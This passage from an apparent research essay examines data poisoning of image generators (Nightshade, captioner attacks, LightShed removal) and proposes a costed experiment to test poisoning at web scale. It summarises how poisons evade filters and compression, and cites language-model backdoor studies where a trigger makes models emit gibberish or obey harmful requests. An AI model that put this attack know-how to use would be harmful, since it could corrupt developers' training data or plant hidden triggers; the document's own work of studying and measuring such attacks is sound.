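The alteration has to fool the image encoder of the generator that trains on it. Two papers from the same laboratory disagree about whether an alteration made for one model will work on others. Wu and colleagues write that it will probably have little effect. In Shan and colleagues' transfer tests, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time when the attacker used a different model from the target. The four generators tested differ in architecture and training data, and one of them, DeepFloyd, doesn't use Stable Diffusion's kind of image encoder, so the results count against Wu and colleagues' view. But four models are a small sample, and an alteration that works on them may still do nothing to a generator whose encoder the attacker has never seen. For closed generators, fooling the encoder may be the step most likely to fail, and outsiders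 can't check whether it works.

Processing may also damage the alteration before training begins. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), the Nightshade team said that the effect survives cropping, compression, added noise and screenshots. But their paper gives no success rates for these cases, and the user guide recommends resizing pictures before running the tool for best results. Social media sites often resize and compress pictures after upload, when the artist can't run it again. An inexpensive and very useful test would be to pass poisoned pictures through a few popular sites before training.

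### Poison aimed at the captioner

Machine captioning also gives attackers a new target. Wu and colleagues altered pictures so that a captioner would describe them wrongly. For example, a picture of a statue might get a caption about a cat, and the developer's own software would then create a poisoned sample with a mismatched caption.

The attack fooled three open captioners 71–93% of the time. For the training experiments, Wu and colleagues used only pictures that had fooled the captioner. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 25 of these pictures per concept gave a 58% success rate, which rose to 89% with 100 pictures and 95% with 125. A model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisons for each of 25 concepts, had a 97% success rate.

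These figures have the same weaknesses as Nightshade's. The fine-tuning corpus had only 12,500 pairs, and a quarter of them were poisoned when each of 25 concepts had 125 poisons. The from-scratch result comes from a single trained model. Also, an attacker who can't test the developer's captioner has to publish extra images because some won't fool it.

The number of extra images needed depends on the captioner. The standard version of the attack fooled unfamiliar captioners less than 1% of the time. A version designed to transfer to such captioners fooled Microsoft's commercial service 42% of the time and Google's 45%, but the open model CogVLM only 19%. When Wu and colleagues trained generators on the pictures that had fooled Microsoft's and Google's services, the attack succeeded 82% and 73% of the time, respectively.

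Defenses were much less effective when the attacker had prepared for them. At a setting that discarded 5% of clean pairs, an alignment filter removed every basic poison, but only 6% of those from an attacker who knew the filter and 13% of those designed to transfer. JPEG compression before captioning stopped the basic attack completely, but an attacker who planned for it still fooled the captioner 89% of the time. Using three captioners and choosing among their captions largely at random reduced this to 38%, but the poison that got through still gave the attack a 60% success rate.

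The second check in *LLaDA-Image* might catch such poisons, since it tests whether captions match their pictures. But one of the two models that write the captions also runs this check. If that model mislabels a poisoned picture as a cat, it may repeat the error when it checks the caption, so a developer would do better to use an unrelated model for the check.

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to both companies. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact but gave no public reasons, so its reply is better evidence of the company's priorities than of the actual risk.

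### LightShed

The strongest result against Nightshade itself comes from *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that detects poisoned pictures and removes the alteration. The tool learns from examples, which anyone can make by downloading Nightshade and running it on ordinary pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed's main steps as suppressing what the picture shows, amplifying the pattern left by Nightshade, estimating the alteration and subtracting it.

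Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. If that detection rate held, about four of the 19,700 poisons estimated earlier for Stable Diffusion 2's pretraining data would get through. The 47% that Shan and colleagues' alignment filter caught therefore looks badly out of date as an estimate of what a determined developer could catch. Their experiment was a fair test of a general-purpose filter, but a developer can build a filter specifically for Nightshade.

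The detection rate applies to pictures like those LightShed was trained on. A new version of Nightshade might leave a different pattern, although Foerster and colleagues found that one trained model could recognize alterations made by several tools. Pictures already online can't benefit from a new version. Pleimling and colleagues point out that someone can protect a picture only once, while methods of defeating that protection can keep improving for as long as the picture exists.

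They also found that removing protection may not require a special tool. They gave ordinary image-to-image models a protected picture and a prompt such as "Denoise this image", and this removed the alterations made by six protection schemes. The six included Mist but not Nightshade. On Mist, their method did better than LightShed in a study with human raters.

Neither paper shows that any developer cleans its data this way. LightShed's code is available only by email request and only for research, according to the project page. Cleaning can also be slow. Wu and colleagues tested DiffPure, an older purification method, and needed more than 26 days to process 50,000 images on one Titan RTX. At that speed, the same GPU would take about 148 years to process *MONET*'s 103.8 million images. Running a small detector first and cleaning only the images it flags should take far less time.

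The Nightshade team doesn't seem to have published a reply to LightShed. The home page of the University of Chicago's Glaze announces changes in version 2.1 that resist "a new attack", but doesn't mention LightShed. Shan and colleagues did anticipate good detectors in the original Nightshade paper. They argued that even if developers could spot the poison efficiently, they would leave those pictures out, which is what the artist wanted. That is a good answer to detection alone, but not to removal, because a developer who removes the poison can still train on the picture.

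### After the poisoned training run

Production models are trained further after learning from web images. Nightshade's test with 200,000 random clean image-text pairs covers only part of this later training, because developers choose fine-tuning data far more selectively and preference tuning works differently from ordinary training.

*The Alignment Illusion*, for example, poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning so that prompts for "joker" produced images of Donald Trump. The study then tuned the model on varied "joker" prompts, using a clean reward model that scores how well images match their prompts and how good they look. The poison's effect shrank steadily during this tuning.

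This is close to the best case for the developer, because every prompt concerned the poisoned word. Ordinary preference tuning covers many subjects. It will probably include many prompts about dogs and may include none about Fauvism, so it should protect common concepts better than rare ones.

The strength of the poison matters as well. The method used here generates a group of pictures for each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. If the poisoned model still draws a real joker 10% of the time, a group of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one. If it does so 1% of the time, the chance falls to 15%, and the tuning has much less to work with. (The group size is only an illustration.)

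The paper mainly studies poisoning of preference data, and its attack succeeded in up to 96.88% of cases. But the attacker has to get image comparisons into the developer's rating process, which posting art online doesn't do.

No poisoning study tracks a poisoned model through to its release in a product. Before a release, a developer can generate pictures of thousands of common things and check them automatically. If "dog" produces cats, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. A product may also rewrite the prompt or work from a picture that the user uploads. A fault in a common word would therefore be unlikely to reach many users, but a fault in an obscure style might be noticed only by the artists who work in that style.

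### Has a public generator ever been damaged?

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of poisoned images making a public generator draw the wrong thing. The evidence from outside the laboratory is mostly about interest in the tools. Shan and colleagues counted 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total by 2025.

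Download counts are a poor measure of how many poisoned images exist. The total includes Glaze, which isn't meant to damage general-purpose models, and one person may download several versions. Poisoned images are also hard to count online because the user guide advises against labeling them.

Even a large number of poisoned images could have no visible effect. Suppose artists had posted a million Nightshade images, spread evenly over 1,000 concepts. At the survival rates in the first row of the earlier table, about three per concept would reach training. We would then see no failures even if Nightshade worked as well as reported. Artists probably favor some subjects, so a few concepts might get many more images, but perhaps still too few to cause failures.

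Damage from poisoning could easily escape notice, so the lack of visible failures doesn't show that the attack is harmless. A partly poisoned model may draw dogs with six legs, but users are accustomed to malformed legs in generated images. A user who asked for a dog and got a cat would have no way to trace the error to poisoned data. The developer might be able to, but has little reason to announce it. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about their work before publication, and their paper reports no response.

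A rough calculation shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose you think it equally likely that poisoning has damaged some public generator and that it hasn't. If a damaged generator would have led to a documented case only 10% of the time, then the absence of any case lowers the probability of damage from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 47\%$$

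The lack of public reports of poisoning is much stronger evidence against dramatic claims than against modest ones. If poisoning had made a leading generator produce cats whenever users asked for dogs, or had ruined its images altogether, people would have noticed within hours.

### A deterrent or a laboratory effect?

The Nightshade team's case for the tool rests on deterrence and doesn't depend on breaking a leading generator. In a statement quoted by DailyAI, they said the aim was to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing became a reasonable alternative. Shan and colleagues argue that large companies have at least promised to respect requests not to collect pictures, while smaller ones have no incentive to. Because a developer can't be sure which pictures are poisoned, and removing the effect from a trained model is difficult, on this view even a modest risk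 of a ruined update may be enough to change behavior.

Poisoning is most plausible against a small firm that updates an open checkpoint with pictures from a few art sites. The attacker knows the encoder, and the firm may collect most of what a community posts, have only dozens of clean image-text pairs for one style, and lack the staff to build a detector. But its losses are limited because it can keep the old checkpoint, test the new one before release, and repeat a fairly cheap training run without the suspect pictures.

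Critics think the protection is mostly illusory and that believing in it could harm artists. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection". Artists who trust the tools may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Experts quoted by Scientific American warn that cloaking tools aren't a long-term way to protect livelihoods, though the article also describes the comfort artists take in them.

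LightShed shows that artists can't rely on Nightshade against a developer who is willing to strip it out. Nightshade can still work as a deterrent, because some developers will leave out a few art sites if cleaning the images costs more, but there is no evidence that any have done so. A developer's statement that it had avoided a site or bought licenses because of Nightshade would be better evidence of deterrence than another high success rate on Stable Diffusion.

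### Which results apply to which trainer?

| Trainer | Mismatched-caption results | Perturbed-image results |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm updating a Stable Diffusion checkpoint, with web captions | Apply fairly directly | Apply fairly directly |
| The same firm, with machine-written captions | Apply only if the pictures also fool the captioner | Apply to common objects, doubtful for styles and names |
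| Developer training from scratch on a filtered web corpus | Apply only to the extent that it keeps web captions | Thousands of poisons rather than 100, if its encoder resembles the attacker's |
| Developer of a leading closed generator | No poison count applies | No poison count applies |

For the small firm, "fewer than 100" poisons in the update could plausibly be enough if the update is about as small as the ones in the studies and the firm doesn't run a detector like LightShed. The number that artists would have to publish is a separate figure.

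A closed developer's generator also learns what "dog" means from pictures with that word in their captions, so enough consistent, misleading examples could in principle corrupt what it learns. Nobody outside the company can say whether that would take a thousand pictures or ten million, or whether the perturbed images now online would mislead its encoder at all.

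## What would a web-scale test require, and which cheaper tests come close?

A direct test would train generators from random weights on hundreds of millions of captioned images, with and without poison. At 2022 prices it would have cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody seems to have run it. Training has since become so much cheaper that a reduced version would now cost roughly $100,000.

### The ideal experiment

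The experimenter would start with 600 million image-text pairs, about as many as Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on, and draw random subsets of 200 million and 60 million. They would test each corpus with 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 poisons for a given concept. Corpus size and poison count must vary independently to separate the effect of the count from that of the concept share.

Each of the 15 combinations would get three training runs with different random seeds. Clean and poisoned runs would otherwise use identical settings. People who didn't know which model had produced each picture would judge whether it showed the concept, the destination or neither.

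That makes 45 runs, which would cost $27 million at the $600,000 that Shan and colleagues cite for training the first version of Stable Diffusion. Verma and colleagues estimate $10 million for a single concept, which is consistent with the same price per run, since finding a threshold below 100,000 images by repeatedly halving the range requires training about 17 models, at a total of $10.2 million.

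### What training from scratch costs now

Training a competitive generator is still expensive. *Z-Image* (2025) reports using 314,000 GPU-hours, at just under $630,000, for a model that follows prompts about as well as the best open ones. A poisoning experiment can use a weaker model, as long as it reliably draws, for example, a dog when "dog" hasn't been poisoned.

The most useful reference point is *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study that ran more than 300 controlled experiments to find out which design choices improve a generator. Its standard run trained a 0.9-billion-parameter model on 168 million public images for 31 hours, using 64 of Google's TPU v6e chips. (The 64 in the machine's name, v6e-64, could refer to chips or cores, but Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* lists one core per chip.) At the $2.70 per chip-hour listed in Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units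 (TPUs)*, one run costs about $5,400.

Two other projects cost even less. *Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model on 37 million real and synthetic images for $1,890. *PRX Part 3* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a one-day run for about $1,500.

| Model | Parameters | Training images | Computing | Price | Output quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 6 billion | Undisclosed | 314,000 H800 hours | Under $630,000 | 88.1 on DPG-Bench |
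| i1, final model | 3 billion | 163 million | 708 hours on a TPU v5p-128 | About $190,000 | 86.7 on DPG-Bench |
| i1, standard run | 0.9 billion | 168 million | 31 hours on 64 TPU v6e chips | About $5,400 | 84.7 on DPG-Bench |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 1.16 billion | 37 million | 2.6 days on 8 H100s | $1,890 | Fréchet distance of 12.7 on COCO |
| PRX, one-day run | Not given | Three synthetic collections | 24 hours on 32 H200s | About $1,500 | Usable, with some odd anatomy and textures |

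DPG-Bench tests how well pictures follow detailed prompts. The standard i1 run scored slightly higher on it than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (84.1), although its pictures are only 256 pixels wide and it renders text poorly. Both i1 prices are estimates based on list prices. The larger one assumes that a v5p-128 has 64 chips with two cores each, and would double if the machine has 128 chips.

At the rate of the standard i1 run, one pass over each corpus in the ideal experiment would cost about $270,000 for all 45 runs, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The $270,000 covers only the computing for training, not collecting, storing and captioning 600 million images. Sehwag and colleagues also exclude the encoding of images and captions from their $1,890, explaining in the supplement to *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025) that it is a one-time cost shared by many runs. A poisoning study could share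 that cost too, because all its runs can reuse the same encoded clean pairs.

A few thousand dollars is enough to train one clean model and one poisoned model on 37 million images. If those images had the same mix of concepts as LAION, an average concept would have about 61,000 clean pairs, 27 times as many as in the data Shan and colleagues used to train their model from scratch. That budget would not cover repeated runs at several corpus sizes.

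The cheapest recipes also change what an experiment can test. The PRX run trains directly on pixels without an image encoder, so it can test mismatched captions but not images perturbed to fool an encoder. Sehwag and colleagues hide up to 75% of each image's patches during most of training, and nobody knows how that affects a poison. Both train partly or wholly on synthetic images, which are probably more consistent than web images. If poison gains strength from the variety of clean web images, as Shan and colleagues argue, a synthetic corpus would make it look weaker than it would be on web data.

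### The precedent from language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, comes closest to the ideal experiment. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination with three seeds. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from the effect of a bigger model.

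The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poison's share of the corpus hardly mattered.

But the concept share may still matter despite this result. A rare trigger phrase has essentially no clean examples, so poison makes up essentially all of the phrase's examples in a corpus of any size. For "dog", the number of clean examples grows with the corpus, and each one reinforces the meaning that the attacker wants to replace. We'd expect the language-model result if only the count matters, but also if the concept share matters and there is a minimum count. In the formula $n = a + 0.02c$ from the section on continued training, these experiments give evidence about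 the minimum, $a$, but none about how the requirement grows with clean data.

The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper have a similar limitation. Souly and colleagues trained a model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse those that didn't. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, but the added examples were harmless instructions, which don't contradict the poison. The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples.

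### A from-scratch experiment with images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran the right kind of experiment on image generators, though not on poisoning. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on corpora with different numbers of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones, and measured how often it produced unsafe images. Every model in the table trained for 100,000 updates of 256 images each, and the fourth column is calculated from those settings.

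| Corpus | Unsafe images | Share | Unsafe images trained on, counting repeats | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 310,000 | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 310,000 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 2.5 million | 26.2% |

The same 96,000 images had a much larger effect in the smaller corpus. When the images made up an equal share of each corpus, corpus size made no significant difference. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the proportion of such images rather than their number.

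The two experiments handled training length differently, which may be why this result seems to contradict the language-model one. The language-model experiments trained longer on larger corpora, so 250 poisoned documents gave the same exposure at every corpus size. Friedrich and colleagues fixed the number of updates, so their model repeated a small corpus more often. It saw the 96,000 poisoned images eight times as often in the smaller corpus, which could explain the larger effect there even if their share of the corpus didn't matter.

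Another run counts against that explanation. With unsafe images at 0.6% of the corpus, doubling the length of training raised the rate of unsafe outputs only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share of unsafe images at the original training length raised it by 1.6 percentage points. So the share seems to matter in its own right, at least once a model has trained for long enough.

How far this applies to poisoning is uncertain. The unsafe images had accurate captions and didn't contradict anything else in the corpus. Even the smallest nonzero share, 0.6%, is about 180 times that of 20,000 poisons among 600 million pairs.

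### Cheaper designs and their biases

An experimenter can train on several small corpora, find the poison count needed in each, and extend the fitted curve to web scale. The main risk is that the curve bends beyond the largest corpus tested. Training length can also bias the slope. With a fixed number of updates, each poison is repeated more often in small corpora, which makes attacks on large corpora look harder than they would with equal repetition. With a fixed number of passes, models trained on small corpora get less training and may generate poor images even without poison.

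A small corpus can still produce a good generator. Zeng and colleagues cut the number of different images from 88 million to 4.4 million while keeping the training length the same, and the DPG-Bench score fell only from 85.6 to 84.7. A tiny model would be enough for debugging. *MiniDog* (2026) describes an image generator for dog breeds that trains in about an hour on four consumer graphics cards, but such a model couldn't show how poison behaves among millions of unrelated pictures.

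Instead of repeating all of training, an experimenter can save checkpoints during one run and resume training from each one with poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, an open family of language models released with intermediate checkpoints and saved optimizer states. They resumed training halfway through and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the poisoning rate. They also found that putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the attack.

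This design overstates the attack's strength if the experimenter measures success right after adding the poison, because a lot of clean training would usually follow real poison. Further clean training did weaken the language-model attack. The results also all depend on a single original run, so random variation in that run could affect every one of them. An image version would need a generator released with its intermediate checkpoints, optimizer state and data.

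**Continued training at a realistic concept share.** Another option is to keep the usual checkpoint but match the concept share to the one expected at web scale. This fails with a small random update. An average concept has about 164 clean pairs in 100,000, so a 2% share would mean three poisons. An attack also needs some minimum number of poisons, and three would almost certainly do nothing, so the design would make poisoning look harder than it is.

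Adding clean pictures of the concept solves this. With 10,000 clean dog pictures in the update, a 2% share is about 200 poisoned pictures. The test still favors the developer in two ways, because the checkpoint was already trained on pictures of dogs and the update contains a far higher proportion of them than a web corpus would. It takes little enough compute to run on many concepts, but it can't show how a model learns "dog" when the poison is present from the start of training.

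**Estimates from existing models.** Verma and colleagues compared imitation of people and artists without training any models. The table gives the threshold for each group, which is the number of images at which imitation improved sharply.

| Model | Training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 2.3 billion pairs | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
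| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion pairs | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The larger dataset has 2.5 times as many pairs, and its thresholds are 1.2 to 1.7 times as high. The thresholds would be equal if poisoning required a constant number of samples, and 2.5 times as high if it required a constant share of the dataset, so the result falls between the two. But the two groups of models also use different text encoders, and Verma and colleagues think this explains the difference in thresholds.

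Besides ruling out other differences between people, the method assumes that images of different people are equally easy to learn from and that every image of a person contributes equally. The exceptions show how it can fail. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 images, too few to explain the model's good imitation of her, but another 12,177 used the spelling "Thandie". Cacee Cobb had 706 images, but the model imitated her badly, probably because she was alone in only six of them.

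The thresholds agree fairly well with human judgment. Fifteen people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings matched the threshold's prediction 82.5% of the time. But the thresholds are probably too low for poisoning, since most of these names had no earlier meaning to displace.

### A design worked through

A series of training runs based on the standard i1 run could show whether poisoning requires a constant number of poisoned pairs or a constant share of the dataset. The runs would use random subsets of 20, 40, 80 and 160 million pairs from the public images that Zeng and colleagues assembled. Each run would make two passes over its subset, so the same number of poisoned pairs would give the same exposure to poison at every size.

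An experimenter can test many attacks on one model, because poisoning one concept barely affects distant ones. They would choose 30 unrelated concepts of about average frequency and give each 0, 100, 400, 1,600 or 6,400 perturbed images, with six concepts at each level. At each corpus size, they would train five models, rotating the levels so that every concept gets each level once, and a sixth model with no poison. The perturbed images would make up at most 0.26% of the corpus in total, far below the levels that damage a whole model.

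For 20 of the concepts, the number of clean pairs would grow with the corpus, from about 33,000 to 263,000. For the other 10, the experimenter would delete clean pairs from the larger corpora, including pairs with closely related words, to keep the number at about 33,000. This would separate the effect of the poison's share of the concept from the effect of its share of the whole corpus.

| Corpus | Passes | Runs | Estimated cost |
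|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2 | 6 | $5,000 |
| 40 million | 2 | 6 | $10,000 |
| 80 million | 2 | 6 | $20,100 |
| 160 million | 2 | 6 | $40,200 |
| 20 million, repeated with new seeds | 2 | 5 | $4,200 |
| 20 million, trained for longer | 16 | 5 | $33,500 |

The 34 runs would cost about $113,000 in total. Making the 192,000 perturbed images would take another 5,000 hours on the processor that Shan and colleagues used, and less on a newer one. The repeated runs measure how much results vary by chance. The longer runs have as many updates as those on 160 million pairs, so they show whether extra training alone changes the result.

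The corpus should contain mostly short captions and some long ones, and the test prompts should include both kinds. When Zeng and colleagues trained only on long captions, the model scored 0.17 on a test with short prompts, compared with 0.47 when at least four fifths of the captions were short. A model trained only on long captions might fail on "a photo of a dog" even without poison.

For each concept and corpus size, the experimenter would estimate $n_{50}$, the number of poisons that spoils half of the pictures a clean model gets right, and then fit

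$$\log n_{50} = \alpha + \beta \log N$$

where $N$ is the corpus size. A $\beta$ of 0 means that the same number of poisons works in any corpus, and a $\beta$ of 1 means that the number grows in proportion to the corpus.

| What determines success | The 20 concepts with growing clean data | The 10 concepts with fixed clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of poisons | $\beta$ near 0 | $\beta$ near 0 |
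| Share of the concept's pairs | $\beta$ near 1 | $\beta$ near 0 |
| Share of the whole corpus | $\beta$ near 1 | $\beta$ near 1 |

If the estimate for each concept is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the standard error of $\beta$ for the first group is about 0.1, easily small enough to tell 0 from 1. Errors for concepts in the same run would be partly correlated, so the real standard error would be somewhat larger.

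The poison counts are a guess based on the 2% rule. If the true requirement is nearer 9%, even 6,400 poisons would be too few for the largest corpus. A trial run on 20 million pairs costs about $840 and would show whether to raise the counts. Reaching 600 million pairs would require extrapolating the fitted line less than fourfold, compared with 600-fold from the existing from-scratch model.

### A reporting checklist

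Most of the problems described so far would be much smaller if papers reported a few more numbers.

- **The corpus size, and the clean and poisoned pairs for each concept.** Nightshade's corpus size is uncertain by a factor of two.
- **The learning rate, batch size, number of updates and average repetitions of each poison.** The Nightshade paper omits these for continued training.
- **Results for a clean model that went through the same training.** It is unclear whether Nightshade's pretrained checkpoints had such a control.
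- **The number of independently trained models and the spread between them.** The Nightshade paper gives neither.
- **Separate rates for the destination, other wrong subjects and unrecognizable pictures.** Nightshade's success rate combines all three.
- **The judge's exact version, labels and cut-off, with a blind human check.** The two Chicago papers' CLIP scores can't be compared directly.
- **The full list of concepts, with a result for each.** Nightshade's printed list doesn't match its description, and averages can hide failures.
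- **Success rates by type of prompt, with the length of the training captions.** Both lengths can change the result.
- **The number of poisons before and after filtering.** Nightshade's filter test started with more poisons than the attack needed.
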